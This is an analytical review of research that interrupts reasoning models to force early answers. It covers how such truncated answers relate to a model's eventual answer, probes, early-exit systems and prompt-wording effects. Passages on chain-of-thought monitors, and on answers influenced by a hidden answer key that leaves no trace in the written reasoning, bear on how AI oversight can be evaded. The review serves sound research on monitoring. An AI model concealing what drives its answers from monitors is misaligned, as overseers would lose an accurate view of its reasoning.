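Forced answers still provide causal evidence about steps. Suppose two runs share the same question and first i − 1 steps, and one also includes step i before both are stopped. The experimenter controls everything that differs between them, so F(i) − F(i − 1) is the true effect of adding step i if reasoning then stops. Scalena and colleagues can therefore fairly describe truncation as a causal measure of a step's marginal contribution. The experiment is also cleaner than most in medicine, where Pearl points out that some direct effects are hard to estimate because researchers can seldom test the same patient both with and without a treatment. With a language model, the experimenter can restart from the same prefix as many times as they like.

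The effect resembles what statisticians call a controlled direct effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines this for a treatment, an outcome Y and an intermediate variable that the treatment may influence:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

This is the average effect of the treatment (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) when the experimenter fixes the intermediate variable at m. For a forced answer, the treatment is step i, the outcome is whether the model answers a, and the intermediate variable is all the reasoning that would have come after step i. The experimenter fixes it at "none". The match is loose in one respect, because a model would rarely stop mid-calculation on its own, which makes "none" an unusual value for the later reasoning.

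The result depends on the choice of m. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug. If the drug works only with aspirin, a trial that forbids aspirin will find no effect, and a trial that gives everyone aspirin will find a benefit. Similarly, a step that states the answer might raise F by 0.80 when nothing follows it, but removing that step might make almost no difference if the experimenter keeps a later check that restates the answer.

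According to the textbook, a controlled direct effect also can't capture an indirect one. In the constructed example, step 2 picks the right method, which affects the answer only through the calculation that follows. Forced answering removes that calculation, so it also removes the effect of step 2.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured the total and direct effects of details in a prompt. Their model diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. They let it reason freely with and without a detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured the total effect on how often it reached the correct diagnosis. Then they added the detail to the prompt, kept the reasoning the model had written without it, and forced an answer at the point where forced answers had settled. This direct effect was about 7% of the total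 effect for the patient's sex and 14% for a field labeled "query on thyroxine". Most of the influence came through the written reasoning. The experiment varied prompt details, not reasoning steps, but it shows how little of a total effect a forced answer may capture.

The forced comparison also differs from normal reasoning, where the model can replace a missing step. If someone deleted step 6 of the constructed example and let the model continue, it would write step 6 again. Forcing an answer after step 5 removes step 6 and also prevents the model from rewriting it.

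### When a jump equals a step's advantage

Let G(i) = V(i) − F(i). This is how much the model gains by continuing to reason after step i instead of stopping there. Rearranging gives:

F(i) − F(i − 1) = [V(i) − V(i − 1)] + [G(i − 1) − G(i)]

The change in forced-answer accuracy equals the step's advantage minus the change in G, the value of further reasoning. At step 6 of the constructed example, the advantage is zero and G falls from 0.80 to 0, which accounts for the entire jump. At step 2, the advantage is 0.45, but G rises by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.95, so forced-answer accuracy does not change. The jump equals the advantage only if the step leaves G unchanged.

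This happens when further reasoning would make no difference at either point. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two options and cannot tell which is right, so it picks B half the time whether or not it may continue reasoning. If it then writes "I'll go with B" and keeps that answer, F and V for B both rise from 0.5 to 1. Bachmann and colleagues found some traces in which V stayed near zero until very late and then rose sharply, and they attribute nearly all of these to lucky guesses. A forced-answer curve could well jump at the same place.

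The two also coincide if the model actually stops at each of the two points, for instance because it reaches a token limit or because a program ends reasoning early to save money. The model then doesn't continue freely, and the user gets the forced answer. At the natural end of a trace, however, F(n) and V(n) can be equal even though the changes leading up to them differ. In the constructed example, both curves finish at 1.00, but one step earlier F was 0.20 and V was already 1.00.

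## What forced-answer curves show in recent reasoning models

Studies of reasoning models published in 2026 often find that forced answers match the model's final answer long before the trace ends, especially on easy questions. Some researchers write that the model has already decided by that point, or that the rest of the trace is a performance. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) write more cautiously in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that their measurements show "which answer is available, not when the model decided".

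### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that marks questions with known errors, and they removed the marked questions. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

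- **Forced answers.** They stopped the model and made it choose an option.
- **Attention probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. This one took a weighted average of the activations over the whole prefix, using weights it had learned, and turned it into a probability for each option. The training examples were prefixes of random length, labeled with the option the model eventually chose.
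- **A monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the first model seemed to be heading toward. The prompt told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet point to an answer.

The best attention probe averaged 88% accuracy over all positions in R1's MMLU traces. A probe that read the activations of only one token averaged 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels averaged 28%.

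The probe is trained to predict the answer the model reached by continuing, so an ideal probe would output the continuation value, V, while a forced answer gives F. Real probes can use only what they extract from the activations, so a probe's confidence can rise because the answer has become easier to extract, even if V has not changed. Probing can show that the activations contain information about the coming answer, but it can't show that the model uses that information, because reading activations doesn't change the model's run.

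### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were well above chance from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the gap between the monitor and the other two methods "performative" reasoning, but say they don't mean to accuse the models of deception.

To measure this, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes at 5% intervals along the trace. Suppose forced-answer accuracy climbs steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's climbs steadily from 30% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.65, so the gap is 0.55. A gap near zero means that new text improves both at about the same rate.

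| Model and questions | Forced answers vs. monitor | Probe vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

The gap between forced answers and the monitor is about 50 times larger on the easier questions for R1, but less than twice as large for GPT-OSS, so the evidence that hard questions bring out "genuine" reasoning comes mainly from R1. The gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, which favor "N/A" over an early guess, and it might have been smaller if the monitor had been instructed to guess sooner.

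In a trace about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe of the model's activations gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before any reasoning. The probability stayed above 90% while R1 went through all four options three times. The review may still have been useful, since it might have exposed a mistake if there had been one. Testing that would require changing the review and letting the model continue.

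On GPQA-Diamond, R1's answers could be recovered by forced answering at about the same rate as the text began to point to them. This fits with the model working out the answer as it wrote, but averages over many questions can't show which paragraph led to the answer in any one trace.

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. The larger models can probably recall more of the answers without reasoning, so whether a question needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the question. Forced answers did worse than probes in the smaller models, perhaps because those models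 handle interruption poorly.

### Backtracking

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Actually, that's wrong". These remarks would be hard to take at face value if models also made them when the answer was never in doubt. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step where a model backtracked, had a realization or reconsidered. They then picked out the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

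Such turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but by these figures they were still about half as common in confident traces as in the others. Difficulty could explain the link, because a hard question may make a model both less certain and more likely to backtrack.

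A closer test is whether turning points occur near shifts in the probe. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift when the probability of the top option changed by 20 percentage points between steps, and looked at windows of ten steps. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and other window lengths and thresholds gave quite different results. The results therefore don't establish whether writing "Wait" changes a model's answer or a change already under way leads the model to write "Wait".

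### How often the answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tracks how the forced answer changes from sentence to sentence. It calls the sequence of answers an answer trajectory and each change a switch. The paper reports that, with brief flips filtered out, the forced answer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed in only 32% of traces. In those traces, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last switch.

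These averages combine four very different tasks. In one, the model writes a search query, and two queries count as the same answer if their meanings are close enough. In another, it picks one tool from a list.

| Task (Qwen3-4B, brief flips removed) | Traces with a switch | Switches per trace | Tokens after last switch | Share of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33% | 0.61 | 867 | 43% |
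| Numeric answer | 77% | 1.64 | 1,193 | 52% |
| Search query | 37% | 0.41 | 107 | 45% |
| Tool selection | 1% | 0.02 | 856 | 57% |

Three-quarters of the numeric answers changed at least once, but almost none of the tool choices did. The token counts seem to cover only traces where the answer changed, since the whole text of any other trace would count as coming after the decision. If so, the figure for tool selection comes from about a dozen traces out of a thousand.

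Filtering also increases the share of tokens that come after the last switch. On problems from the 2026 AIME, that share was 16% in the raw data and 33% after filtering. The filter removes even genuine changes in the last sentence or two, because the trace ends before the new answer has lasted long enough to count.

An answer that settles early may be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, 67% of the tokens came after the last filtered switch, but the model's accuracy was 5.2%, so the answer it settled on early was usually wrong.

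This evidence doesn't fully support the words "decide" and "explain" in the paper's title. The forced answer stopped changing, but another switch may have been quite possible while the model was still writing. A check that confirms a result leaves the forced answer unchanged, but the same check might have corrected a wrong result in another run. The results also don't show that reasoning as a whole is dispensable. Removing all of it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 on numeric ones.

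### Content or mere length

Forced answers might improve along a trace for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a longer prompt, the general style of step-by-step reasoning or a few suggestive words. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on five open models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families.

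The researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length and recorded the probabilities of the answer options at each cut. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. The researchers then replaced the real text with three kinds of substitute of the same length.

| Text in the reasoning block | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning (points) |
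|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Length and style can't explain the improvement, because random tokens had almost no effect and another question's reasoning often made results worse. Carlon and colleagues repeated the controls with two of the models and a different way of scoring the options. The models scored about 18 points lower with another question's trace than with the original.

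The experimenters controlled what was in the reasoning block, so this is good causal evidence that the content of the prefix affects the answer. But the evidence applies to the prefix as a whole, including any answer the trace has already stated. A late prefix may contain a line like "so it must be C", which the model only has to copy. Shuffled text would still contain that letter, which may be why it helped a little. The controls therefore can't separate the benefit of working through a problem from the benefit of reading its answer.

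The models also got 7% to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions right with no reasoning but wrong with the full trace. Their confidence rose along the trace whether they were right or wrong, so a high, stable forced-answer probability is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### Handing a trace to another model

Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's unfinished trace to another, usually stronger, model. They used only prefixes where the first model's forced answer was wrong. The second model had to answer immediately in one condition and could reason further in the other, which gives both its F and its V on the same text.

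| Second model correct on GPQA-Diamond | After 20% of the trace | After 80% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 21–34% | 16–25% |
| After further reasoning | 43–68% | 26–50% |

Further reasoning helped every pair of models, with average gains ranging from 17.5 to 36.6 points across pairs, and the results on MMLU-Pro were similar. A wrong forced answer therefore often comes from a prefix that a model can still recover from, though many of these prefixes would seem unrecoverable if judged by forced answers alone.

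The second model often repeated the first model's mistake, a pattern Ballon and colleagues call anchoring. When it answered immediately on GPQA-Diamond, it gave the same wrong option 28% to 51% of the time after a fifth of the trace, and 50% to 66% after four-fifths. When it reasoned further before answering, the rate after four-fifths fell to between 30% and 57%.

Two things make these rates harder to interpret. The questions that the first model still gets wrong after 80% of its trace are probably harder than those it gets wrong after 20%, which would lower the second model's success even if longer prefixes did no harm. Also, a stronger model might have solved many of the questions unaided, so its recovery doesn't show that the wrong trace contained anything useful, though Ballon and colleagues suggest it did.

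### Forecasts that barely improve with reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found an extreme case of early availability in a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Most prompts included several news articles. The researchers closed the reasoning block before the model had written anything in it, forced an answer, and compared it with the answer the model gave after reasoning as usual. They ran each version ten times on each of 302 test questions.

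Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model also stated almost the same confidence with or without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. By contrast, on the grade-school word problems in *The Last Word Often Wins*, forcing an answer early in the reasoning almost never produced a correct one.

The forced and reasoned forecasts were similarly accurate but often differed. The forced forecast matched the most common reasoned forecast on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets drawn from other news coverage. Random variation between runs may account for some of the mismatches. Most of the others did not affect accuracy because both forecasts were wrong. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases, led to the same wrong answer in 72%, and led to a different wrong answer in about a quarter.

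According to the abstract, forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". For two-thirds of the test questions, the model could give the answer it usually reached from the prompt alone. This doesn't show whether the model used the reasoning it did write, because it could have reached the same forecast both from the prompt alone and through that reasoning. Reasoning may also have had little chance to improve the forecasts, since Sarfati and colleagues found that when the model's forced answer was wrong, the correct answer was usually missing from its list of candidates.

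### Early exit

An engineer can save tokens by stopping a model before it finishes reasoning, which is called early exit. The user then receives the forced answer, so that answer must be good enough, but it doesn't matter which step produced it. Ideally, the engineer would also know G, the gain from further reasoning, and stop when it no longer justified the extra tokens. No one knows the correct answer during a real run, so early-exit systems rely on signs that the model can already produce it.

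Dynasor, a system that Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, describe, looks for agreement between successive forced answers. At regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, it inserts the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box. It records the model's answer, deletes the inserted text and lets the reasoning resume. It then computes how many of the last w answers match the latest one:

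agreement = (number of the last w answers equal to the latest) / w

The system stops the model when agreement reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose w is 4, the threshold is 1, and the forced answers to the earlier sum are 9,801, 9,801, 9,901, 9,901, 9,901 and 9,901. The model stops at the sixth answer. Dynasor leaves out answers that contain words like "wait" or "hmm" because it treats those words as signs of doubt.

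On problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens but could typically give the correct answer after 830. A real stopping rule can't save all of the difference, because it has to wait for several answers to agree. Fu and colleagues report saving up to 50% of compute with no loss of accuracy, across several ways of organizing a model's reasoning. The rule will also stop on a wrong answer if the model keeps giving it. This is partly intended, since a model stuck on a wrong answer may gain nothing from more tokens, but the rule will also cut off a model that was about to correct its answer.

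DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, uses confidence instead of agreement.

1. The system waits until the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
2. It replaces that word with a prompt for a trial answer.
3. It takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in the trial answer and averages these probabilities.
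4. If the average is above a threshold, it closes the reasoning block and the model gives its final answer. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and the model resumes its reasoning.

In the first tests, on four models fine-tuned on R1's output, this shortened traces by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the 2026 conference version, Yang and colleagues tested 11 models on 10 benchmarks and reported reductions in length of 19% to 80% and accuracy gains of 0.3 to 5 points. Individual results can depend on very few questions. In the first version, the 14-billion-parameter model solved three more of the 30 AIME problems and two fewer of the 40 problems from another competition.

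Yang and colleagues found problems that a model got right only when they stopped it early, because it later reasoned its way to a wrong answer. The text after the stopping point can therefore change the answer. Early exit can still work well on average, as long as the later text spoils roughly as many answers as it corrects.

A model's confidence in a trial answer is not always a reliable signal. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident, and that DEER therefore also required them to close the reasoning block themselves after the trial answer.

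Probes avoid the need to interrupt the model. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a probe that estimates whether an intermediate answer is correct. Stopping when the probe's confidence reached 85% saved about 24% of the tokens, with accuracy of 88.2% against 88.6% for full traces. Boppana and colleagues used the option their probe rated most likely as the answer, so the model never had to give one. Their headline savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, depend on how confident the probe must be. With a threshold of 95%, this saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of its original accuracy, and 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss. For GPT-OSS, it saved 61% and 26%, keeping 95% and 98% of the original accuracy.

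Sarfati and colleagues use forced answers to decide whether a model should reason about a question at all. They force an answer at the start and measure how widely the model's probability is spread over different candidates. Reasoning added about two points of accuracy for the third of questions with the least spread, and about four points for each of the other two thirds. But the model still got only 13% of the questions with the most spread right after reasoning, and the researchers suggest looking up more evidence for these instead. A classifier that uses the forced answers to pick which questions to answer immediately saved 30% to 47% of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

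Stopping a long trace is also different from asking for a short one. GPT-OSS models have settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort traces with high-effort traces cut to the same length. Answers from the finished traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. A forced answer measures what a model can do with the text it has written so far. The model may have been able to do much better with the same number of tokens if it had reasoned briefly from the start.

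## How stopping the model changes its answer

A forced answer depends partly on how the experimenter stops the model and on what else is in the prompt. It can therefore mislead even an experimenter who only wants to know when an answer becomes available, not which step produced it.

### The detection-extraction gap

At every tenth of a trace, Wang and Zhu forced one answer from the prefix and also let the model continue freely from it eight times. The share of the eight continuations that end correctly estimates the continuation value, V. Wang and Zhu call the shortfall in accuracy of forced answers relative to free continuations the detection-extraction gap, which is roughly G = V − F from the earlier comparison of the two curves.

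The paper's main example is Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, in the "thinking" mode that writes a reasoning block before the reply. The paper counts a problem as recoverable if at least six of its eight continuations are correct. With the trace cut at 10%, 70% of the 500 problems were recoverable, but only 34% of the forced answers were correct. The abstract gives a failure rate of 42% among recoverable cases, but this seems to be 208 failures divided by all 500 problems. Divided by the roughly 350 recoverable problems, the rate is about 59%. The paper also gives success rates of 75%, 80% and 82% for free continuation from the same point, using other measures or subsets of the problems.

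The gap was larger for GPT-OSS 120B, with 92% for free continuations and 22% for forced answers. On GPQA-Diamond, only 19% of its forced answers were right, which is worse than guessing, so some of them were probably not answer options at all.

Two of the problems show how forced answers fail. One is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The numbers form 50 pairs that each come to −1, so the answer is −50, and all eight continuations from the first tenth of the trace reached it. The forced answer was 50, without the minus sign, and it was still 50 after 80% of the trace. A forced-answer curve for this problem would therefore stay at zero almost to the end.

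The other problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f repeatedly gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. All eight continuations reached 256, but the forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu describe 4 as f(1), but f(1) is 2, and 4 is f(f(1)). This failure doesn't count against forced answering, because the model may have only got as far as 4 when it was stopped. The missing minus sign is harder to explain this way, because it persisted for most of the trace.

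Wang and Zhu sorted all 208 failures into three groups: about 59% were replies of one or two characters, 30% were intermediate results, and 11% were near misses such as a wrong sign. Wang and Zhu think the short replies come from a reflex to answer immediately. But many correct answers to these problems are just as short, so length alone doesn't show what went wrong.

### How much of the gap comes from the wording

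Wang and Zhu repeated the test with five suffixes on 100 problems per model, again at 10% of the trace. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-8B still writes out a solution, but a much shorter one.

| Suffix | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ending in an answer box | 35% | 27% | 26% |
| More natural wording | 41% | 28% | 23% |
| Softer wording ("answer is") | 35% | 29% | 18% |
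| "Final answer:" | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Request for a bare number | 5% | 22% | 0% |
| *Free continuation, for comparison* | *80%* | *78%* | *94%* |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the same prefixes was 5% or 41%, depending only on the suffix. An experimenter who happened to ask for a bare number would have concluded that almost no answers were available.

To explain the gap, Wang and Zhu use the total variation distance between two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of outcomes:

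d(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P be the distribution of answers under free continuation and Q the distribution when the experimenter forces an answer. One possible choice of A is the set that contains only the correct answer, a. The maximum can't be smaller than the difference for that one set, so:

d(P, Q) ≥ |P(a) − Q(a)| ≥ V(i) − F(i)

This completes the proof. If 80% of free continuations and 35% of forced answers are correct, the two distributions are at least 0.45 apart.

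The inequality is true of any two distributions, so it can't show why these two differ. Forcing an answer adds a suffix and also removes the rest of the reasoning, which averaged about 2,200 tokens at this cut. Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to a shift caused by the suffix, but missing reasoning can produce a gap by itself. In the constructed six-step example, F was 0.05 and V was 1.00 after step 2, even though the suffix had no fault. Only comparing suffixes isolates the effect of their wording. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 75 points with the worst suffix and 39 with the best, so wording accounts for at least 36 of the 75. The other 39 could come from the missing reasoning, a flaw that all five suffixes share, or both.

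Wang and Zhu also ranked the suffixes by how unusual they expected each to be for a model, and the average gaps followed the same order. The evidence is weak because the three smallest gaps are within four points of each other. For Qwen3-8B, the suffix they ranked most unusual did better than "Final answer:".

Two details of Wang and Zhu's procedure may have affected the size of the gap. In their formula, the suffix comes straight after the partial trace, without a marker to close the reasoning block, whereas *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* closes the block first. Wang and Zhu also compared eight sampled continuations with a single greedy answer, which can count as wrong even if the correct answer was almost as likely.

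### Knowing an answer and being able to work it out

Wang and Zhu write that the model "knows" the answer but cannot "say" it when forced to answer. Free continuation is weak evidence for this, because the model could solve the problem while continuing. Continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original traces. A model that already had the answer could have finished sooner, although reasoning models often write more than they need to.

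The model could also solve most of these problems from scratch, and the first tenth of the trace added only the 1.4 points mentioned earlier. In a smaller test on 50 problems, about 90% of continuations were correct after 2% of the trace, or about 60 tokens, which is barely enough to restate the question.

In another test, Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in the first tenth of the trace with random ones. The success rate fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%, and they conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. A simpler explanation, that the model worked around the damaged text and solved the problem from the question, fits the result at least as well.

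On harder questions the prefix contributes more. GPT-OSS 120B got 78.3% of solvable GPQA-Diamond questions right from scratch, 81.7% after a tenth of the trace and 87.1% after half. Some of what the model had written clearly helped, but it could have helped without containing the answer. A high V shows that the model can still reach the correct answer. To argue that the answer is already present, a researcher needs a test that prevents further written reasoning, such as forced answers with several suffixes or a probe of the model's activations.

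### An early exit that uses free continuations

Wang and Zhu used their finding to build an early-stopping method, Black-box Adaptive Early Exit (BAEE). The system pauses the trace after the first tenth and samples eight continuations. If enough of them agree, it returns their most common answer. Otherwise it tries again at the next tenth. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, BAEE matched the 82% accuracy of full traces while skipping 72% of the main trace. Accepting the first forced answer gave 34% accuracy, though this is a crude comparison, since methods such as DEER and Dynasor wait for confidence or agreement before they stop.

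The 72% saving doesn't count the continuations. Wang and Zhu estimate that BAEE uses three to five times as many tokens in total as a single full trace, but eight continuations of the length they measured would bring the total closer to eight times. Even if all eight run in parallel, each takes about as long to write as the rest of the original trace, so the user may not get an answer any sooner.

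### Models that keep reasoning

Some experimenters insert the marker that ends the reasoning block, ‹/think›, and then let the model write its reply in its own words. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined such replies from four models on five benchmarks, using DEER and Dynasor to choose the stopping points. In some replies, the model went on reasoning and later wrote a second end marker, which they call spurious termination. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over the benchmarks.

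| Model | Stopped by DEER | Stopped by Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models wrote a second marker at rates that differ about tenfold, so size alone can't explain the rates. No model wrote a second marker after ending its reasoning naturally. After an inserted marker, the rate depended on how much of the trace was missing. For R1-Distill 14B on MATH-500, it was low when DEER cut less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when DEER cut more than nine-tenths.

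The text before the second marker looks like the reasoning that was cut off when the model was stopped. It tended to be longer when more reasoning had been cut (correlation 0.67), and it contained nearly all of the "Wait"s. In the eight AIME problems where R1-Distill 14B resumed reasoning after DEER stopped it, the median reply had 4,674 tokens before the second marker and 463 after it.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model attended too little to the inserted marker. To test this, they added a constant to the marker's attention score for every token of the reply. A constant of 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to other tokens by e⁴, or about 55. For R1-Distill 14B with DEER, this lowered the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average reply from 1,252 tokens to 667. Boosting other tokens did not clearly help, and boosting the token just before the marker worsened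 the results. This is good causal evidence that attention to the marker helps end the reasoning. Attention to the marker explains less about QwQ-32B, where a smaller boost lowered the rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model wrote a second marker in 60% of replies even when it had done no reasoning beforehand.

The resumed reasoning helped the model answer correctly. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where R1-Distill 14B had resumed reasoning, the boost lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Crediting the original replies to the prefix alone would therefore have overestimated how accurately the model could answer from the prefix.

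Counting second markers also misses some of the extra reasoning. With an empty reasoning block, Qwen3-14B never wrote a second marker, but its replies averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after full reasoning. The type of question also affects whether a model gives a bare answer. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), Qwen3-32B in a no-thinking setting never gave one to open-ended mathematics questions, but gave them more readily when the same questions included an answer to check or options to choose from.

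### A short suffix or an open reply

Adding an answer box right after the marker leaves much less room for extra reasoning. In Koh and colleagues' tests on R1-Distill 14B with DEER, it cut the average reply from 1,252 tokens to 136, and accuracy stayed about the same (74.2% against 73.3%).

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut traces at fixed fractions of their length. When they only closed the reasoning block, early cuts on hard problems produced replies up to ten times as long as usual. Requiring a boxed answer tended to shorten the replies to mathematics problems, but it also lowered accuracy. The results probably differ from DEER's because of where the cuts fell. DEER stops a model only when the model is confident in a trial answer, so demanding that answer loses little accuracy, whereas a cut at a fixed early point often comes before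 the model has one. On programming tasks, the required format made little difference, because the models kept reasoning in comments inside the code.

A short suffix with a tight token limit therefore estimates F. An open reply lets the model reason further by an unknown amount, so its accuracy will usually fall between F and V. Where it falls depends on the model, the question and the cut, which makes open replies hard to compare across models or along a trace.

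A third procedure limits the number of tokens and doesn't force an answer. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of problems with no reasoning but only 17% when they capped its reasoning at half the usual length. They suggest incomplete reasoning misleads models. But they describe no suffix to force an answer, so they may have counted a model as wrong when it ran out of tokens before answering. With a cap of 10%, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored zero or close to it, as one would expect if they never reached an answer.

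Interventions can also change how a model uses the text it has written. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) altered a digit in GPT-OSS 20B's written additions and checked whether the next sum changed to match. It did 21% of the time when the model's attention was free to adjust to the altered text, and 73% of the time when they fixed attention to patterns from normal runs. They concluded that the test had altered the process it was meant to measure. They did not force answers, but the suffix used to force an answer is also text the model didn't write, and it might cause a similar shift.

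### An answer key in the prompt

The definition of F(i) includes the question as well as the steps, and in practice "the question" means the whole prompt. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They had a 3-billion-parameter model write tutor-style explanations for 1,000 grade-school word problems. In one condition, the prompt included a private note with the correct answer, and the model had to write as if it were deriving that answer from the problem.

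Each explanation received a TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) score, the area under its forced-answer accuracy curve. The explanations were cut at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so the score runs from 0 to 0.9. A higher score means that the answer was available earlier. A second test, called context-masked replay, repeated the forced answers on the same explanations with the private note removed from the prompt.

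| Explanation | Accuracy with no explanation | Accuracy after the first 10% | Median TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the key | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.375 |
| Written with the key, key still in the prompt | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| Written with the key, key removed | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.375 |

With the key in the prompt, the model gave the correct answer in 998 of 1,000 cases before it had any explanation. Removing the key cut accuracy at the 10% mark from 0.997 to 0.126, about the same as for explanations written without the key.

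In one problem, a woman uses an ounce of sunscreen per hour and spends four hours outside on each of eight days, so she needs 32 ounces, or four 8-ounce bottles. With the key in the prompt, the forced answer was 4 at every cut, which gave a TRACE score of 0.9. Without the key, the same text produced wrong answers such as 8 and 5 until the explanation was complete. Only the last strip under the curve then has any area, so the score is 0.25 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.125.

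Masking measures what the written text contributes, but not whether the model used the key. Shen and colleagues tested that separately by planting a wrong key, the correct answer plus one. Accuracy fell from 78.2% with no key to 61.3% with the wrong one, and 272 of the 387 wrong answers were the planted number. So a key can strongly influence the final answer even if the early part of the explanation gives no sign of it.

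This result comes from one small model on easy problems, but a forced answer always depends on the whole context, not just the trace. This matters even without a planted answer key, because a model may be able to recall the answer from the question alone.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) has a related difficulty. It tracks the probability of a planted answer along traces that end in that answer without mentioning the cue. The probability reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was misleading evidence, but not until 72% of the way through when the cue was an answer. An answer cue might act later, but the paper acknowledges that it has no matched traces without a cue, so the model might usually settle on an answer that late anyway.

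### Practical checks

A few extra runs can reveal most of these problems. Trying several suffixes shows how much the result depends on wording. If one suffix elicits the correct answer far more often than guessing would, the answer was available, so the most successful suffix gives the best estimate of availability. The experimenter should choose that suffix on a separate set of questions, to avoid picking one that did well by chance. Models may need different suffixes, and Boppana and colleagues used one forcing prompt for DeepSeek-R1 and another for GPT-OSS 120B.

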